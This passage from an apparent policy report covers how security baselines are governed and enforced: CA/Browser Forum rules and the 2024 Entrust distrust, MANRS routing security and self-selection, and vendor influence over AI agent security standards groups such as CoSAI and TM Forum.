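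The EU has a less direct method. When the European Commission cites a standard under a law, companies that follow the standard can presume that they meet the law's corresponding requirements. ETSI has made the document easier to use in this way by relating the document's developer and operator roles to those in the EU's AI Act. However, the Estonian catalogue's entry for EU legislation is blank, which suggests that the Commission has not cited the document.

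For agents, the insurance route is still mostly a proposal. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) suggested that insurers use NIST's criteria when deciding whom to cover. An insurer could charge the wholesaler less for limiting payments to approved accounts, and could refuse a claim if the wholesaler had lied about doing so. But to set the discount, the insurer would need to know how much the control reduces losses, and companies have published little data on what their agents' failures cost.

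## Web certificates: a baseline that browsers enforce

The baseline for web certificates became binding mainly because browser makers refuse certificates from companies that break it. It is also one of the few security baselines whose effects researchers have measured.

### One careless issuer

A web certificate is a file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. When an employee of the wholesaler opens the accounting service's website, the browser checks that the site holds the matching secret key and that a company the browser trusts issued the certificate. That company, called a certificate authority or issuer, must confirm that the applicant controls the domain before issuing the certificate.

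Issuers can generally certify any domain name (Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024, *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)*). Even if the accounting service chooses a careful issuer, a criminal can apply to a careless one for a certificate in the service's name. If the criminal gets the certificate and can redirect the service's traffic, customers will see a normal-looking site and type in their passwords. In 2015, according to the certificate-monitoring company SSLMate, the Chinese issuer CNNIC gave an unrestricted signing certificate to MCS Holdings, which used it to forge certificates for Google.

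The accounting service has the same problem as the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model. However much it spends on its own security, it can't make a distant issuer more careful.

### Two groups with separate votes

Issuers and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. According to Wikipedia's *CA/Browser Forum*, the group had 54 issuers and 11 makers of browsers and similar software as members in May 2022. The Forum adopted the first version of its Baseline Requirements in November 2011, effective the following year. The requirements cover what a certificate must contain, how an issuer must check who controls a domain, and how quickly it must revoke a faulty certificate.

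CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* state that the Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". A proposal needs a sponsor and two endorsers from other members, then at least seven days of discussion and seven days of voting on a public mailing list. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and half plus one of those cast by browser makers, not counting abstentions. Either group can therefore block a proposal, however many members the other has. In July 2026, for example, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) drew votes from 19 issuers but only two browser makers, Apple and Mozilla. All voted yes, but a no vote from either browser maker would have defeated the proposal.

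The Forum's bylaws bar members' affiliates from voting, unlike CoSAI's steering committee rules. A company that both issues certificates and makes a browser must choose one group.

### From audit to removal: the case of Entrust

Enforcement starts with an audit. Issuers need a current one under WebTrust, a scheme run by accountants, or under an ETSI standard, according to AppViewX, which sells certificate software. Audits happen at intervals, so they can miss a fault that starts the next day. Sleevi (2020), in *Ballot SC31*, told the Forum that nobody independently audits the extra requirements that browser makers add to the baseline unless someone has specifically arranged it.

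Public certificate logs fill much of this gap. Anyone can read them, and nobody can alter an entry. According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), it is safe to assume that any certificate a browser receives from a website is in at least one log. The accounting service can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

Anyone can also check the logged certificates with a linter, a program that compares a certificate's contents with the rules. When someone finds a fault, a public incident report follows. In *GoDaddy*, Sleevi reported certificates that exceeded the maximum lifetime and linked to one in the public record, so readers could check it themselves.

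Entrust, a long-established issuer, went through the later stages in 2024. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* reports that Ryan Dickson, who works on Google's Chrome browser, alerted Entrust to a missing field in its extended-validation certificates, for which an issuer also verifies the organisation behind a site. The field, which should have linked to Entrust's published practices, was missing from about 26,668 certificates.

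Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates and did not revoke those it had already issued. It argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing link had no effect on security and that revocation would hurt customers. It also proposed a vote to drop the requirement. After other participants objected, it agreed to revoke the certificates. It should have finished within five days, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of them. Mozilla's list includes other faults that linters had missed. For example, 1,176 certificates lacked the marker that identifies a web server.

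The last step is removal from a browser's list of trusted issuers. On 27 June, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises. Wilson (2024) announced the same penalty for Firefox in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*. He wrote that Entrust's latest commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had made in 2020 and then broken. Apple followed, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust.

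Chrome's cut-off was the end of 11 November. Entrust certificates from before then kept working until they expired, so websites had time to find another issuer. Visitors to a site with a newer one would see a full-page warning. Chrome uses the date in the public log because issuers write the date on the certificate and could backdate it. Forum members had backdated certificates several times, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019).

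Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that the events had "no security implications". He had a point, since the faults on Mozilla's list are mostly missing fields, wrong addresses and late paperwork. But an issuer that takes weeks to revoke harmless certificates may take just as long with dangerous ones, and browser makers would rather discover this through a minor fault, such as a missing link, than after someone has forged a bank's website.

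The penalty largely ended Entrust's business as an independent issuer. By January 2025, Sectigo had bought Entrust's customer contracts, and Entrust was reselling certificates from Sectigo and SSL.com, as Sectigo's Nick France explained in reply to Rowley (2025), in *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*.

The cut-off date worked less well outside browsers. Many other programs copy Mozilla's list of issuers, and Ayer warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that they would cause problems. Participants in Rowley's discussion reported that the project behind curl, a widely used tool for fetching web data, had given up trying to apply the date. A program that can't apply it has to accept all of an issuer's certificates or none. The software that connects an agent to its tools may well have the same limitation.

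Each browser maker set its own date and gave its own reasons. Acting separately probably also reduces the kind of antitrust risk that TM Forum's members would face if they agreed to boycott a supplier together.

### Faulty certificates from 2012 to 2017

In 2018, Kumar, Wang and colleagues measured how well issuers followed the rules (*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*). They wrote a linter, ZLint, with 220 checks based on the Baseline Requirements and an older internet standard for certificates. It covers 95% of the baseline's clauses on a certificate's contents. ZLint classes a broken requirement as an error and an ignored recommendation as a warning. It applies each rule only to certificates issued after the rule took effect.

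The team ran ZLint on 240 million certificates that browsers trusted, collected from public logs and scans of the internet.

| Year of issue | Certificates | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

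The number of faulty certificates fell by 92%, but growth in the number of certificates issued contributed even more to the fall in the percentage. Issuers produced 44 times as many certificates in 2017 as in 2012, so the faulty share would have dropped to about 0.3% even if the number of faulty certificates had stayed the same.

Much of that growth came from Let's Encrypt, a free, automated issuer that opened in late 2015. It had issued 37 million of the 61 million certificates valid in July 2017, and only 13 of those 37 million had errors. The error rate was about 0.2% among all valid certificates, some of which were several years old, and about 0.6% among those from other issuers.

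It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the baseline caused. Linters can't explain the early improvement, because the number of faulty certificates had fallen by 88% by 2015 and the first linter that Kumar and colleagues describe came out in early 2016. But the public logs, which Google started in 2013, and growing pressure from browser makers on issuers may also have helped. The rules applied to every publicly trusted issuer, so there was no comparison group. The figures for 2012 may also be less complete, since they predate the logs.

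Many issuers had error rates well above the average. Nearly half of the 618 issuing organisations had errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and most of these were small. The food company Nestlé, for example, left the same required field out of all 968 of its certificates. An erratum to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* withdrew the high error rates for seven organisations, after two of them reported problems that turned out to be bugs in the checking software. The corrected list still has 17 organisations with errors in every certificate.

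A small issuer can endanger as many sites as a large one, because most issuers can certify nearly any domain. Yet Kumar and colleagues found that people on Mozilla's public mailing list rarely discussed small issuers' faults. Browsers removed one tiny issuer, Venezuela's PROCERT, which had errors in all 39 of its certificates, but they continued to trust many others with similar records.

### Later measurements

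More recent figures are less complete. Mozilla (2024) charted 79 open incidents for the four months to 1 February 2024, and 136 for the period from January to 20 May. The second period is slightly longer and overlaps the first, and Entrust's many reports added to the second count. An increase could also mean that issuers had become more honest about their mistakes.

Entrust left a required link out of more certificates than ZLint found with errors among all those issued in 2017. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because separate guidelines for extended-validation certificates required the link. Still, an automated issuer that misreads the rules once can produce tens of thousands of faulty certificates before anyone notices.

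Linters also need updates as certificate technology changes. *From Public-Key Linting to Operational Post-Quantum X.509 Assurance for ML-KEM and ML-DSA* (2026) tested an existing linter on certificates designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The linter caught some deliberate faults, but it passed a certificate with a forbidden type of signature and crashed on three valid certificates.

### Formatting errors and attacks

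These figures don't measure attacks. A linter examines only the certificate, so it can't detect whether the issuer checked who controlled the domain. According to SSLMate, a researcher obtained an unauthorised certificate for a university in 2015 because the issuer, WoSign, had a weak method for checking domain control. That certificate could have passed all 220 of ZLint's checks. Nestlé's certificates all failed, but their errors didn't let anyone impersonate a website.

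The number of bad certificates is also a poor measure of harm. *TrustBase* (2016) cites a 2011 news report that hackers had spied on 300,000 Iranians with a fake Google certificate. In ZLint's statistics, the fake certificate would count no more than one with a missing link, and would not count at all if it was formatted correctly.

Formatting errors may still be a useful warning sign. Among 16 organisations that had each issued more than 100,000 certificates, those with higher error rates were more likely to lose browsers' trust (a correlation of 0.71). Five of the organisations with the worst rates belonged to two companies, WoSign's owner and Symantec, and the correlation fell to 0.58 when Kumar and colleagues grouped organisations by parent company. They recommend using linters to decide which issuers to examine more closely, not as grounds for removal. They also saw a slight risk that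 issuers would learn to pass the linters without fixing deeper problems.

To show that the baseline reduced attacks, researchers would need to track how many certificates were issued without the domain owner's consent. The logs make this easier, but only the owner knows for certain which certificates it requested.

### Shorter lifetimes and the power of browser makers

The Forum's votes on how long a certificate may last show how much power browser makers have. A short lifetime limits the damage from a bad certificate, and from a good one whose domain has since changed hands. It also requires website owners to replace their certificates more often.

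A proposal to cut the limit on certificate lifetimes from about three years to about one failed in February 2017, according to Helme's *Ballot SC22 reduce certificate lifetimes*. Entrust then proposed a compromise of 825 days, which passed as the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017). Google tried again to get a one-year limit in 2019.

| Vote | Maximum lifetime | Issuers for and against | Browser makers for and against | Result |
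|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 398 days | 11 to 20 | 7 to 0 | Failed |
| 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25 to 0 | 4 to 0 | Passed |

Entrust and others voted no in 2019. Bailey (2019), writing for the company in *Ballot SC22*, said the proposal addressed "hypothetical security issues" without a full analysis of the benefits. He also reported that 81% of the DigiCert customers who answered a survey opposed the change and 70% had no automated way to replace certificates.

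Apple went ahead anyway, announcing in February 2020 that Safari would reject certificates issued from 1 September if they were valid for more than 398 days (Entrust, *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime*, 2020). Mozilla (2020) then surveyed the issuers it trusted and found that all of them intended to comply. It planned to pursue the limit in its own policy even if the Forum voted no again. Issuers already had to follow the limit by July, when the Forum added it to the Baseline Requirements with 15 issuers in favour and four against (Thayer, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC31v3*, 2020).

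Apple also proposed the 2025 change, which passed as the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). It argued that browsers can't reliably tell whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, but they always enforce its expiry date. Shorter lifetimes would also help websites move quickly to new cryptography if someone broke the old kind. The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025).

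Six issuers that had opposed a 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted for a 47-day limit in 2025. Three other opponents, including Entrust, abstained. Some may have changed their minds as automation spread. But they also knew from 2020 that Apple could impose the limit without their agreement, and a yes vote at least gave them a gradual timetable. We therefore can't infer from the vote how many issuers thought the change was a good idea.

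Website owners, who will have to replace certificates about eight times a year instead of once, have no vote in the Forum. Browser makers bear little of that burden. Their power has led to stricter rules than the issuers would have chosen, but they could just as easily use it to impose a bad rule.

### Conditions for enforcement

Enforcement works partly because so few companies make browsers. An online shop can't expect its visitors to switch browsers, so it needs a certificate that all the main browsers accept. An issuer that loses the trust of one major browser therefore becomes useless to most of its customers, which is why Apple could act alone.

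The public logs make violations easy to prove. Faults visible in a certificate are almost certain to be detected, so a smaller penalty is enough, as in the two-firm example. Nothing similar exists for an agent's permissions or payment rules, which stay inside each company's own systems.

Browser makers also have to be willing to use the penalty. Removing Entrust did them little harm, because its old certificates kept working and other issuers were ready to take its customers. In July 2017, Entrust accounted for about 0.2% of valid certificates, while Let's Encrypt accounted for 61%. A browser that stopped trusting Let's Encrypt would soon have shown warnings on a large part of the web and driven away its own users. A gatekeeper for AI agents would have this problem from the start, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on models from three developers.

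## Internet routing: a baseline that networks join voluntarily

Internet routing, the process by which networks decide where to send traffic, has a voluntary security baseline but no gatekeeper comparable to a browser maker. Because networks announce their routes publicly, researchers can compare networks that have joined with those that haven't.

### How a false announcement spreads

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. If two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smaller block. The networks exchange announcements using the Border Gateway Protocol, which has no built-in way to check whether a network is entitled to announce a block.

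On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced a route to a smaller block within YouTube's addresses to cut off the site for users in Pakistan. Its provider, PCCW Global, did not reject the route, which then spread to networks worldwide. For about two hours, YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

YouTube could not have prevented this by securing its own servers. PCCW Global could have stopped it by checking its customer's announcement, but a provider pays for such checks while most of the benefit goes to other companies.

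To protect an address block, its holder publishes a record of which network may announce it, and other networks drop announcements that conflict with the record. The older records are in the Internet Routing Registries, a set of databases with loose checks and many outdated entries. A newer system, Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), uses cryptographically signed records.

If YouTube had published a signed record, PCCW Global's routers could have rejected the false route automatically. But this protection works only if address holders publish records and other networks check them. The check also covers only the network where a route starts, so it misses an attacker who inserts their own network partway along a genuine route.

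### What MANRS requires

Network operators launched Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in November 2014. Comcast, Level 3 and NTT were among the first to join, according to CircleID's *New MANRS Initiative Aims to Improve Security of Internet Routing* (2014). MANRS now has four programmes, for network operators, internet exchanges, cloud companies and equipment makers. The table shows the main rules for operators from MANRS's *Network Operator Actions* (2021).

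| Action | To join | To stay a member |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering: check customers' announcements | Describe the filters, and have made no false announcements in the past three months | Keep the controls in place |
| Coordination: keep contact details current | Answer a test email within 72 hours | Answer a test email every year, and act on routing incidents within 24 hours |
| Registration: publish records of intended routes | Register all address blocks in either system | Keep at least 90% registered |
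| Anti-spoofing: block traffic with a false sender address (recommended only) | Run a test on at least two parts of the network | Nothing yet |

An applicant to MANRS has to run the anti-spoofing test but doesn't have to pass it. MANRS also recommends signed records without requiring them. An operator that runs several networks can join once half of them meet the requirements.

The MANRS Observatory, which the Internet Society launched in 2019, combines public data to rate each operator as Ready, Aspiring or Lagging. For years members got their own results privately, although the headline of The Register's *Mind your MANRS* (2019) said the Internet Society was naming and shaming careless operators. MANRS's *Steering Committee Minutes June 2023* (2023) record plans to publish the scores in July 2023. The ratings are not always right. MANRS's *ISSUE FIXED* told members that some of their reports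 were inaccurate because a processing error had marked registry data as missing.

A group elected by the members can suspend an operator that lapses. If the operator doesn't fix the problem within six months, the group can remove the operator from the list. A removed operator loses the right to use the MANRS logo and can't reapply for a year. This is a much lighter penalty than Entrust's removal from browsers, because the rules don't call for other members to refuse the operator's traffic. The specific grounds for suspension cover unanswered messages and missing registrations but omit poor filtering, even though proper filtering would have stopped the YouTube incident.

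The Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit, now runs the secretariat and the Observatory. The Internet Society Foundation's *MANRS Initiative Succession* lists a $5.25 million grant to the Alliance for 2024 to 2028.

Members may prefer to keep the penalties light. In early 2026, MANRS asked its community what should happen to members that fall short. The 38 respondents slightly preferred letting them leave or stay listed with a bad score to suspending them after a grace period, according to the Internet Society's *Community Survey Results*. They also wanted stronger auditing. MANRS (2026) has since begun reviewing the operator programme and invited non-members to take part.

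### Members and non-members compared

*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) used data from May 2022 to compare how MANRS members and other networks registered and filtered routes. The study sorted networks by their number of customer networks, because filtering gets harder with more customers. Sorting also made the comparison fairer, since about a fifth of large networks were members, compared with fewer than 1% of small ones.

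The team measured registration by checking each network's announced routes against both kinds of record. It measured filtering with public collectors, which receive routes from many networks and show the path each route took. A network that had passed on a route conflicting with a signed record had failed to filter it.

| Size (customer networks) | All own routes validly signed: members | All own routes validly signed: non-members | Passed on no invalid routes: members | Passed on no invalid routes: non-members |
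|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0–2) | 61% | 25% | 99% | 99% |
| Medium (3–180) | 41% | 24% | 91% | 92% |
| Large (over 180) | 13% | 6% | 46% | 36% |

Members were clearly ahead of other networks on signing, but small and medium members did no better at filtering. Among large networks, 11 of 24 members let no invalid routes through, compared with 31 of 86 non-members. That gap would almost have disappeared if two of those 11 members had each let one through.

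The method can also overstate how well a network filters routes. If a neighbour drops an invalid route first, the network never receives it but appears to have filtered it. Small networks pass on so few routes that a score of 99% is weak evidence of how well their filters work.

Another measure gives better evidence that members filter. For each route, Du and colleagues compared how heavily the paths to it relied on members and on non-members. Paths relied more on members for 34% of valid routes and 36% of unsigned ones, but for only 14% of invalid ones. Invalid routes tended to bypass members, probably because of a few large members that carry a lot of traffic.

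An earlier study, *Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain* (2018), also found signs of tighter filtering among MANRS members. But in 2019 Matthew Luckie and colleagues found no evidence that members were better at anti-spoofing, the action that MANRS recommends to operators but does not require.

### How many members fell short

In May 2022, 95% of the member networks in the operator programme met the registration rule, as did 18 of the 21 in the cloud programme. The overall pass rate for filtering was 83%, but that includes 359 networks that passed by default because they carried no customers' routes. Of the 435 that did carry them, 69% passed, but none of the 24 large members did.

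MANRS sets no threshold for filtering, so Du and colleagues counted a network as failing if it passed on even one customer route that didn't meet the registration rules. For the median large member, 2.5% of customer routes fell short. The share was less than 15% for the worst large member, compared with 41% for the worst large non-member.

The registration failures suggest that private reports weren't enough. Over three months, 35 operator networks missed the 90% target in every weekly snapshot. MANRS's rules allow suspension after that long, yet all 35 were still on the membership list. When the researchers contacted six organisations with faulty records, five replied. Two had found the cause and soon fixed it, and the other three were investigating. Two of the five didn't know that MANRS sent monthly reports, and the other three wanted them to contain more actionable information.

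Operators can choose which of their networks to enrol, so a company could leave out its worst ones. About 30% of member organisations had not enrolled all their networks. Six case studies don't suggest that these organisations were hiding bad networks, since most of the unenrolled networks examined met the registration rule in full.

Du repeated the analysis with data from November 2022 in the Internet Society's *85% of MANRS Members Conformant to Actions 1 and 4*. The results had barely changed. Of all members, 96% met the registration rule and 85% met the filtering rule, but 25 of the 27 large members did not meet the filtering rule.

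### Signed routes in 2026

Signing has since spread quickly. IPinfo found valid signed records for 70.3% of routes in September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier. The share had risen by only three or four points in each of the two years before that.

Worldwide, the share of addresses in validly signed routes rose from 53.1% to 65.0%. Much of that increase came from China, where the share rose from 3.7% to 83.0%. Without China, it rose from 58.0% to 63.2%, about the same pace as the year before.

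Fewer networks check the records than publish them. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, put the rate of checking in early 2026 at 26.6% worldwide, ranging from 61.3% in the region that includes the United States to 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific. Even so, invalid routes don't spread far. According to IPinfo, a typical valid route reaches 596 of the routers that feed the public collectors, an unsigned one reaches 595, and an invalid one reaches two. Some invalid routes might not have spread even without checking, for instance if a network announced them only to a collector by mistake. But the difference is so large that checking almost certainly explains much of it.

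A large network that drops a false route also protects the networks that would have received the route from it. Routing security therefore doesn't depend entirely on the weakest network, and not every network has to take part. This is encouraging for shared baselines in general.

### Do careful networks simply join?

None of these figures shows that joining MANRS makes a network more careful, because the networks that choose to join may already differ from the rest (self-selection). Suppose 285 of 1,000 networks already sign all their routes, and 100 of the 1,000 join, including 60 of the 285. Then 60% of members sign everything, compared with 25% of the other networks (225 of 900). Those are almost exactly the rates that Du and colleagues found for small networks, although no network in the example changed its behaviour.

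Du and colleagues describe the difference among medium networks as a "positive impact of MANRS", but a comparison at one date cannot show that MANRS caused it. MANRS's entry rules make the cause harder to identify, because an applicant must register all its routes before it joins. Some applicants probably register their routes in order to qualify, which would be a real effect of the baseline, but on the day they join they look the same as applicants that had registered theirs years earlier.

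The anti-spoofing result fits both explanations. If members were more careful about everything, they should also have been ahead on anti-spoofing, which MANRS recommends but does not require. Networks may do what MANRS requires and little more, or the entry check could select networks that are good at the required actions and no better than average at anything else.

Trends among members can also be misleading, because an average can rise when the membership changes, even if existing members do nothing new. The share of members' address space with signed records rose sharply after 2020, largely because MANRS opened a programme for cloud companies and firms such as Amazon and Cloudflare joined it.

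MANRS membership clearly wasn't enough to get China Telecom to sign its routes. The company joined in late 2020, but in April 2026 its main network still had only four signed entries, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. By July it had 2,768. The delay wasn't necessarily a breach, because China Telecom could have met MANRS's rule through the older registries. The increase followed a campaign by CNNIC, China's national internet registry, which had published its *RPKI Deployment Guide* (2025) with the country's three main telecoms companies and trained hundreds of people.

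By November 2022, members in the Asia-Pacific region had not signed a larger share of their address space than non-members, although individual member networks were still more likely to have valid signed records for at least 80% of their routes. Local campaigns may also explain why members did not lead in address space. Du found that many non-members there had signed their routes through the Japanese and Taiwanese registries, possibly because of those registries' outreach.

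Kentik offers some contrary evidence. Between 2010 and 2019, China Telecom was involved in several major routing leaks, in which a network passes on routes it shouldn't. No major leak has involved a Chinese telecoms company since China Telecom joined MANRS. Better filtering could be the reason, but such leaks were never frequent. More networks elsewhere also began to reject invalid routes in the same years, which would have contained any new mistake.

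MANRS has probably persuaded some networks to register routes they would otherwise have left out, since it checks registration when they join and can measure it afterwards. The evidence that it improves filtering is weaker. Self-selection could account for most of the gap between members and non-members, and a comparison at a single date can't show how much.

### Studies that could separate the two

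A better study would follow the same networks before and after they join. The data for this exist, since the Internet Society gave Du and colleagues each member's joining date and archives of signed records go back to 2011. Researchers could match each new member with a non-member that has the same size and country and a similar track record up to then. If new members went from signing 30% of their routes to 60% while their matches went from 30% to 45%, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points.

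The comparison should start well before the joining date, or it will miss the work that networks do to qualify. Even then, it could mislead, because a network that hires a new head of security might sign its routes and join MANRS in the same month, and it might have signed them even if MANRS didn't exist.

Inviting networks at random would deal with self-selection. Suppose MANRS took 10,000 non-members, picked half at random and offered that half help with joining. Of those 5,000 networks, 1,000 joined, and none of the others did. A year later, 34% of the invited group sign all their routes, compared with 30% of the rest. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between groups of this size. If the invitation affected only the networks that joined, the four-point gap came from that fifth of the invited group, so joining raised their rate by 20 points. The researchers must compare everyone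 they invited with everyone they didn't, because comparing only those who joined would bring self-selection back.

The publication of scores in July 2023 allows an easier test of a narrower question, whether public ratings work. If they do, members with poor scores should have improved faster after that date than non-members with equally poor records. The result would also help MANRS decide whether it can replace suspension with a bad public score, as the survey's respondents slightly preferred.

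## What vendor co-chairs do, and whose interests they serve

Companies decide for themselves whether to lend staff to the groups that write security baselines for agents. Running such a group takes time, so the companies that volunteer tend to be those with the most to gain. Many sell agents, models or security products, and the documents their employees help write can raise or lower demand for what they sell.

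### Cequence and TM Forum

Cequence Security sells software that protects APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) and agents' connections to their tools. TM Forum named it co-chair of the agent security project in March 2026. TM Forum's Guy Lupo welcomed the company as both a member and co-chair in the announcement (Cequence Security, 2026), so it seems to have joined TM Forum at about the same time.

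Lupo said Cequence's telecoms experience would "materially accelerate" agreement on agent security among TM Forum's members. The company promised to share threat intelligence and lessons from its customers' networks. It plans to work on the integrity of agents' connections, including those that use MCP, and on real-time governance and resilience. It will also help coordinate operators, security specialists and standards bodies.

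Cequence gains publicity and early knowledge of what operators will ask for. Its announcement also promotes its AI Gateway, which controls access to applications and data through MCP. The company will help write guidance on the kind of connection this product protects. Dasher, its head of marketing, described the work as "giving back rather than hoarding knowledge for competitive advantage", though sharing useful knowledge can also win the company customers.

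Dasher reported that Cequence analyses about 60 billion interactions a month for its telecoms customers and classes 37% of them as malicious or abusive. If that is right, Cequence has probably seen more attacks than most single operators. But a company that sells protection has a reason to define abuse broadly. The figures also cover application traffic in general, so they are weak evidence of how well Cequence can secure agents.

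Suppose the project has to decide how an operator should prevent unauthorised charges. Under one draft, operators would install a gateway that inspects every message between an agent and its tools. Under another, they would block any charge the customer has not confirmed, as the family-data demonstration did. Both are sensible, but Cequence would earn more from the first. Its staff could prefer that draft in good faith, because people who have spent ten years inspecting traffic are likely to think of inspection first.

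### Formal powers of chairs and leads

Leads at TM Forum and CoSAI organise the work, but they cannot approve a document alone. The table compares the duties TM Forum gives project and workstream leads with those in CoSAI's governance text. TM Forum's list applies to its projects in general and is older than the agent security project.

| | TM Forum lead | CoSAI workstream lead |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Would-be project leaders should start by leading a workstream | The steering committee chooses leads by lazy consensus and reconfirms them every year |
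| Planning | Leads design, planning and validation | Sets meeting agendas and keeps to the committee's roadmap |
| People | Gives participants clear tasks and identifies the companies needed for adoption | Helps contributors vote and secures their agreement on a finished document |
| Text | Drives the team to deliver on time | Manages the public repository and the backlog of proposed changes |
| Final approval | Team and members | Steering committee and board |

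Recruiting is probably the most important of the TM Forum duties. A lead who recruits five security vendors and one operator will get a different discussion than if the numbers were reversed, even if every participant has an equal say.

CoSAI leads influence proposals mainly through the agenda and the backlog. Contributors can propose any change, but each proposal needs meeting time and a reviewer. A lead who dislikes a proposal can't reject it outright, but can keep putting other items first. CoSAI limits this power by having the steering committee decide how many maintainers (the people who manage a repository) must agree before a change enters the main draft.

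The steering committee has at least two co-chairs, whom it elects or reconfirms every two years by a vote of more than half its members. The board can remove them at any time. Workstream leads don't have to work for a sponsor, so an independent expert can run the drafting even though sponsors hold most of the votes on the result.

### Who employs them

CoSAI names the employers of its four most senior chairs, and its MCP paper lists the leads of the agent workstream. ITU records list the employers of the two people who run its focus group on trust and identity.

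| Post | Employers |
|---|---|
| Co-chairs of CoSAI's board | Google and Cisco |
| Co-chairs of CoSAI's steering committee | IBM and Anthropic |
| Leads of CoSAI's agent workstream, January 2026 | IBM, Intel, Adversa AI, and one person with no listed employer |
| Chair and vice-chair of the ITU focus group | Thales and Huawei |
| Co-chair of TM Forum's agent security project | Cequence |

All of these companies sell technology. None is a bank, a hospital or a telecoms operator that mainly uses agents built by others.

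The MCP paper credits 30 people as leads, editors, contributors or steering committee co-chairs. Seven work for IBM, four for Anthropic, three for Dell, and two each for Google and Cisco. Ten other companies have one person each, including Red Hat, which IBM owns. Two people listed no employer. PayPal is the clearest example of a company that would mainly use MCP rather than sell products for it. No university or public agency appears. The list doesn't show how much each person wrote, and the two co-chairs may have contributed little text.

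Anthropic has the most delicate position. It created MCP, helped found CoSAI as a sponsor, and employs a co-chair of the committee that approves technical papers. One of its employees was also one of the paper's three editors. Anthropic had donated MCP to a foundation by the time the board approved the paper, but its reputation still depended on how people judged the protocol.

Anthropic's staff do not appear to have softened the text. CoSAI lists a "fundamental architectural flaw" in how much MCP trusts the parties it connects, and says the protocol lacks built-in support for detailed permission checks. It also warns developers not to rely on a model's own safeguards, which is awkward for Anthropic because it sells models.

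Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the paper's choice of readers. The paper puts MCP's users first and lists the protocol's maintainers as a longer-term audience. This order makes sense because a company can change its own settings today, while a change to the protocol takes months. But it also leaves most of the work to MCP's users. A group run by customers might have started with a list of changes for the maintainers.

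### Influence before anyone votes

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for many years, told Corporate Europe Observatory for *Bias baked in* (2025) that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it as the starting point for everyone else. The finished standard is then easier for them to meet, because it resembles what they already do.

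Few people write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told the same researchers that about 20 members follow the work and at most five do the writing.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI, is an example of how a first draft can shape later work. A Microsoft employee edited it and also became the editor of the related item on the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. According to one expert on both the international and European committees, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt the international text.

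That text defines risk as risk to the organisation, which the expert said would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. The AI Act deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the European Commission agreed that the two did not match. The European committee decided to go through the text line by line, and the dispute delayed the start of its work on quality management by more than a year.

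The expert said nobody had challenged the definition at the international level. People noticed the problem only when a second committee had to apply the definition to a law. A baseline for agents could have a similar flaw if vendors and operators defined loss to include only their own losses and not their customers'.

A company can also donate finished work. Google contributed data to CoSAI's Risk Map, a framework for identifying and reducing AI security risks, and Cisco contributed CodeGuard, a set of security rules for AI coding tools. Each company employs a co-chair of CoSAI's board. These donations saved volunteers much effort, and the open licences let anyone change the material. But editing existing categories is easier than replacing them, so the donor's view of the problem tends to last.

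Another method is to offer a tool as the reference implementation, a working example of what a document describes. The developers of one toolkit for governing agents made this offer to CoSAI's agent workstream and proposed to match the toolkit's controls to each of the workstream's designs. Engineers often copy a reference implementation because it shows how to handle details the document leaves open. If the toolkit can't do something the document requires, the group may also be tempted to change the document.

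Readers copy examples too, so a gap like the one in CoSAI's sample payment rule can spread. Two of the three main threats in Dasher's post, malicious MCP servers and poisoned tools, are threats that a company selling an MCP gateway would want operators to worry about. An employee who approves a fraudulent payment is just as serious a problem, but a gateway would do less to prevent it.

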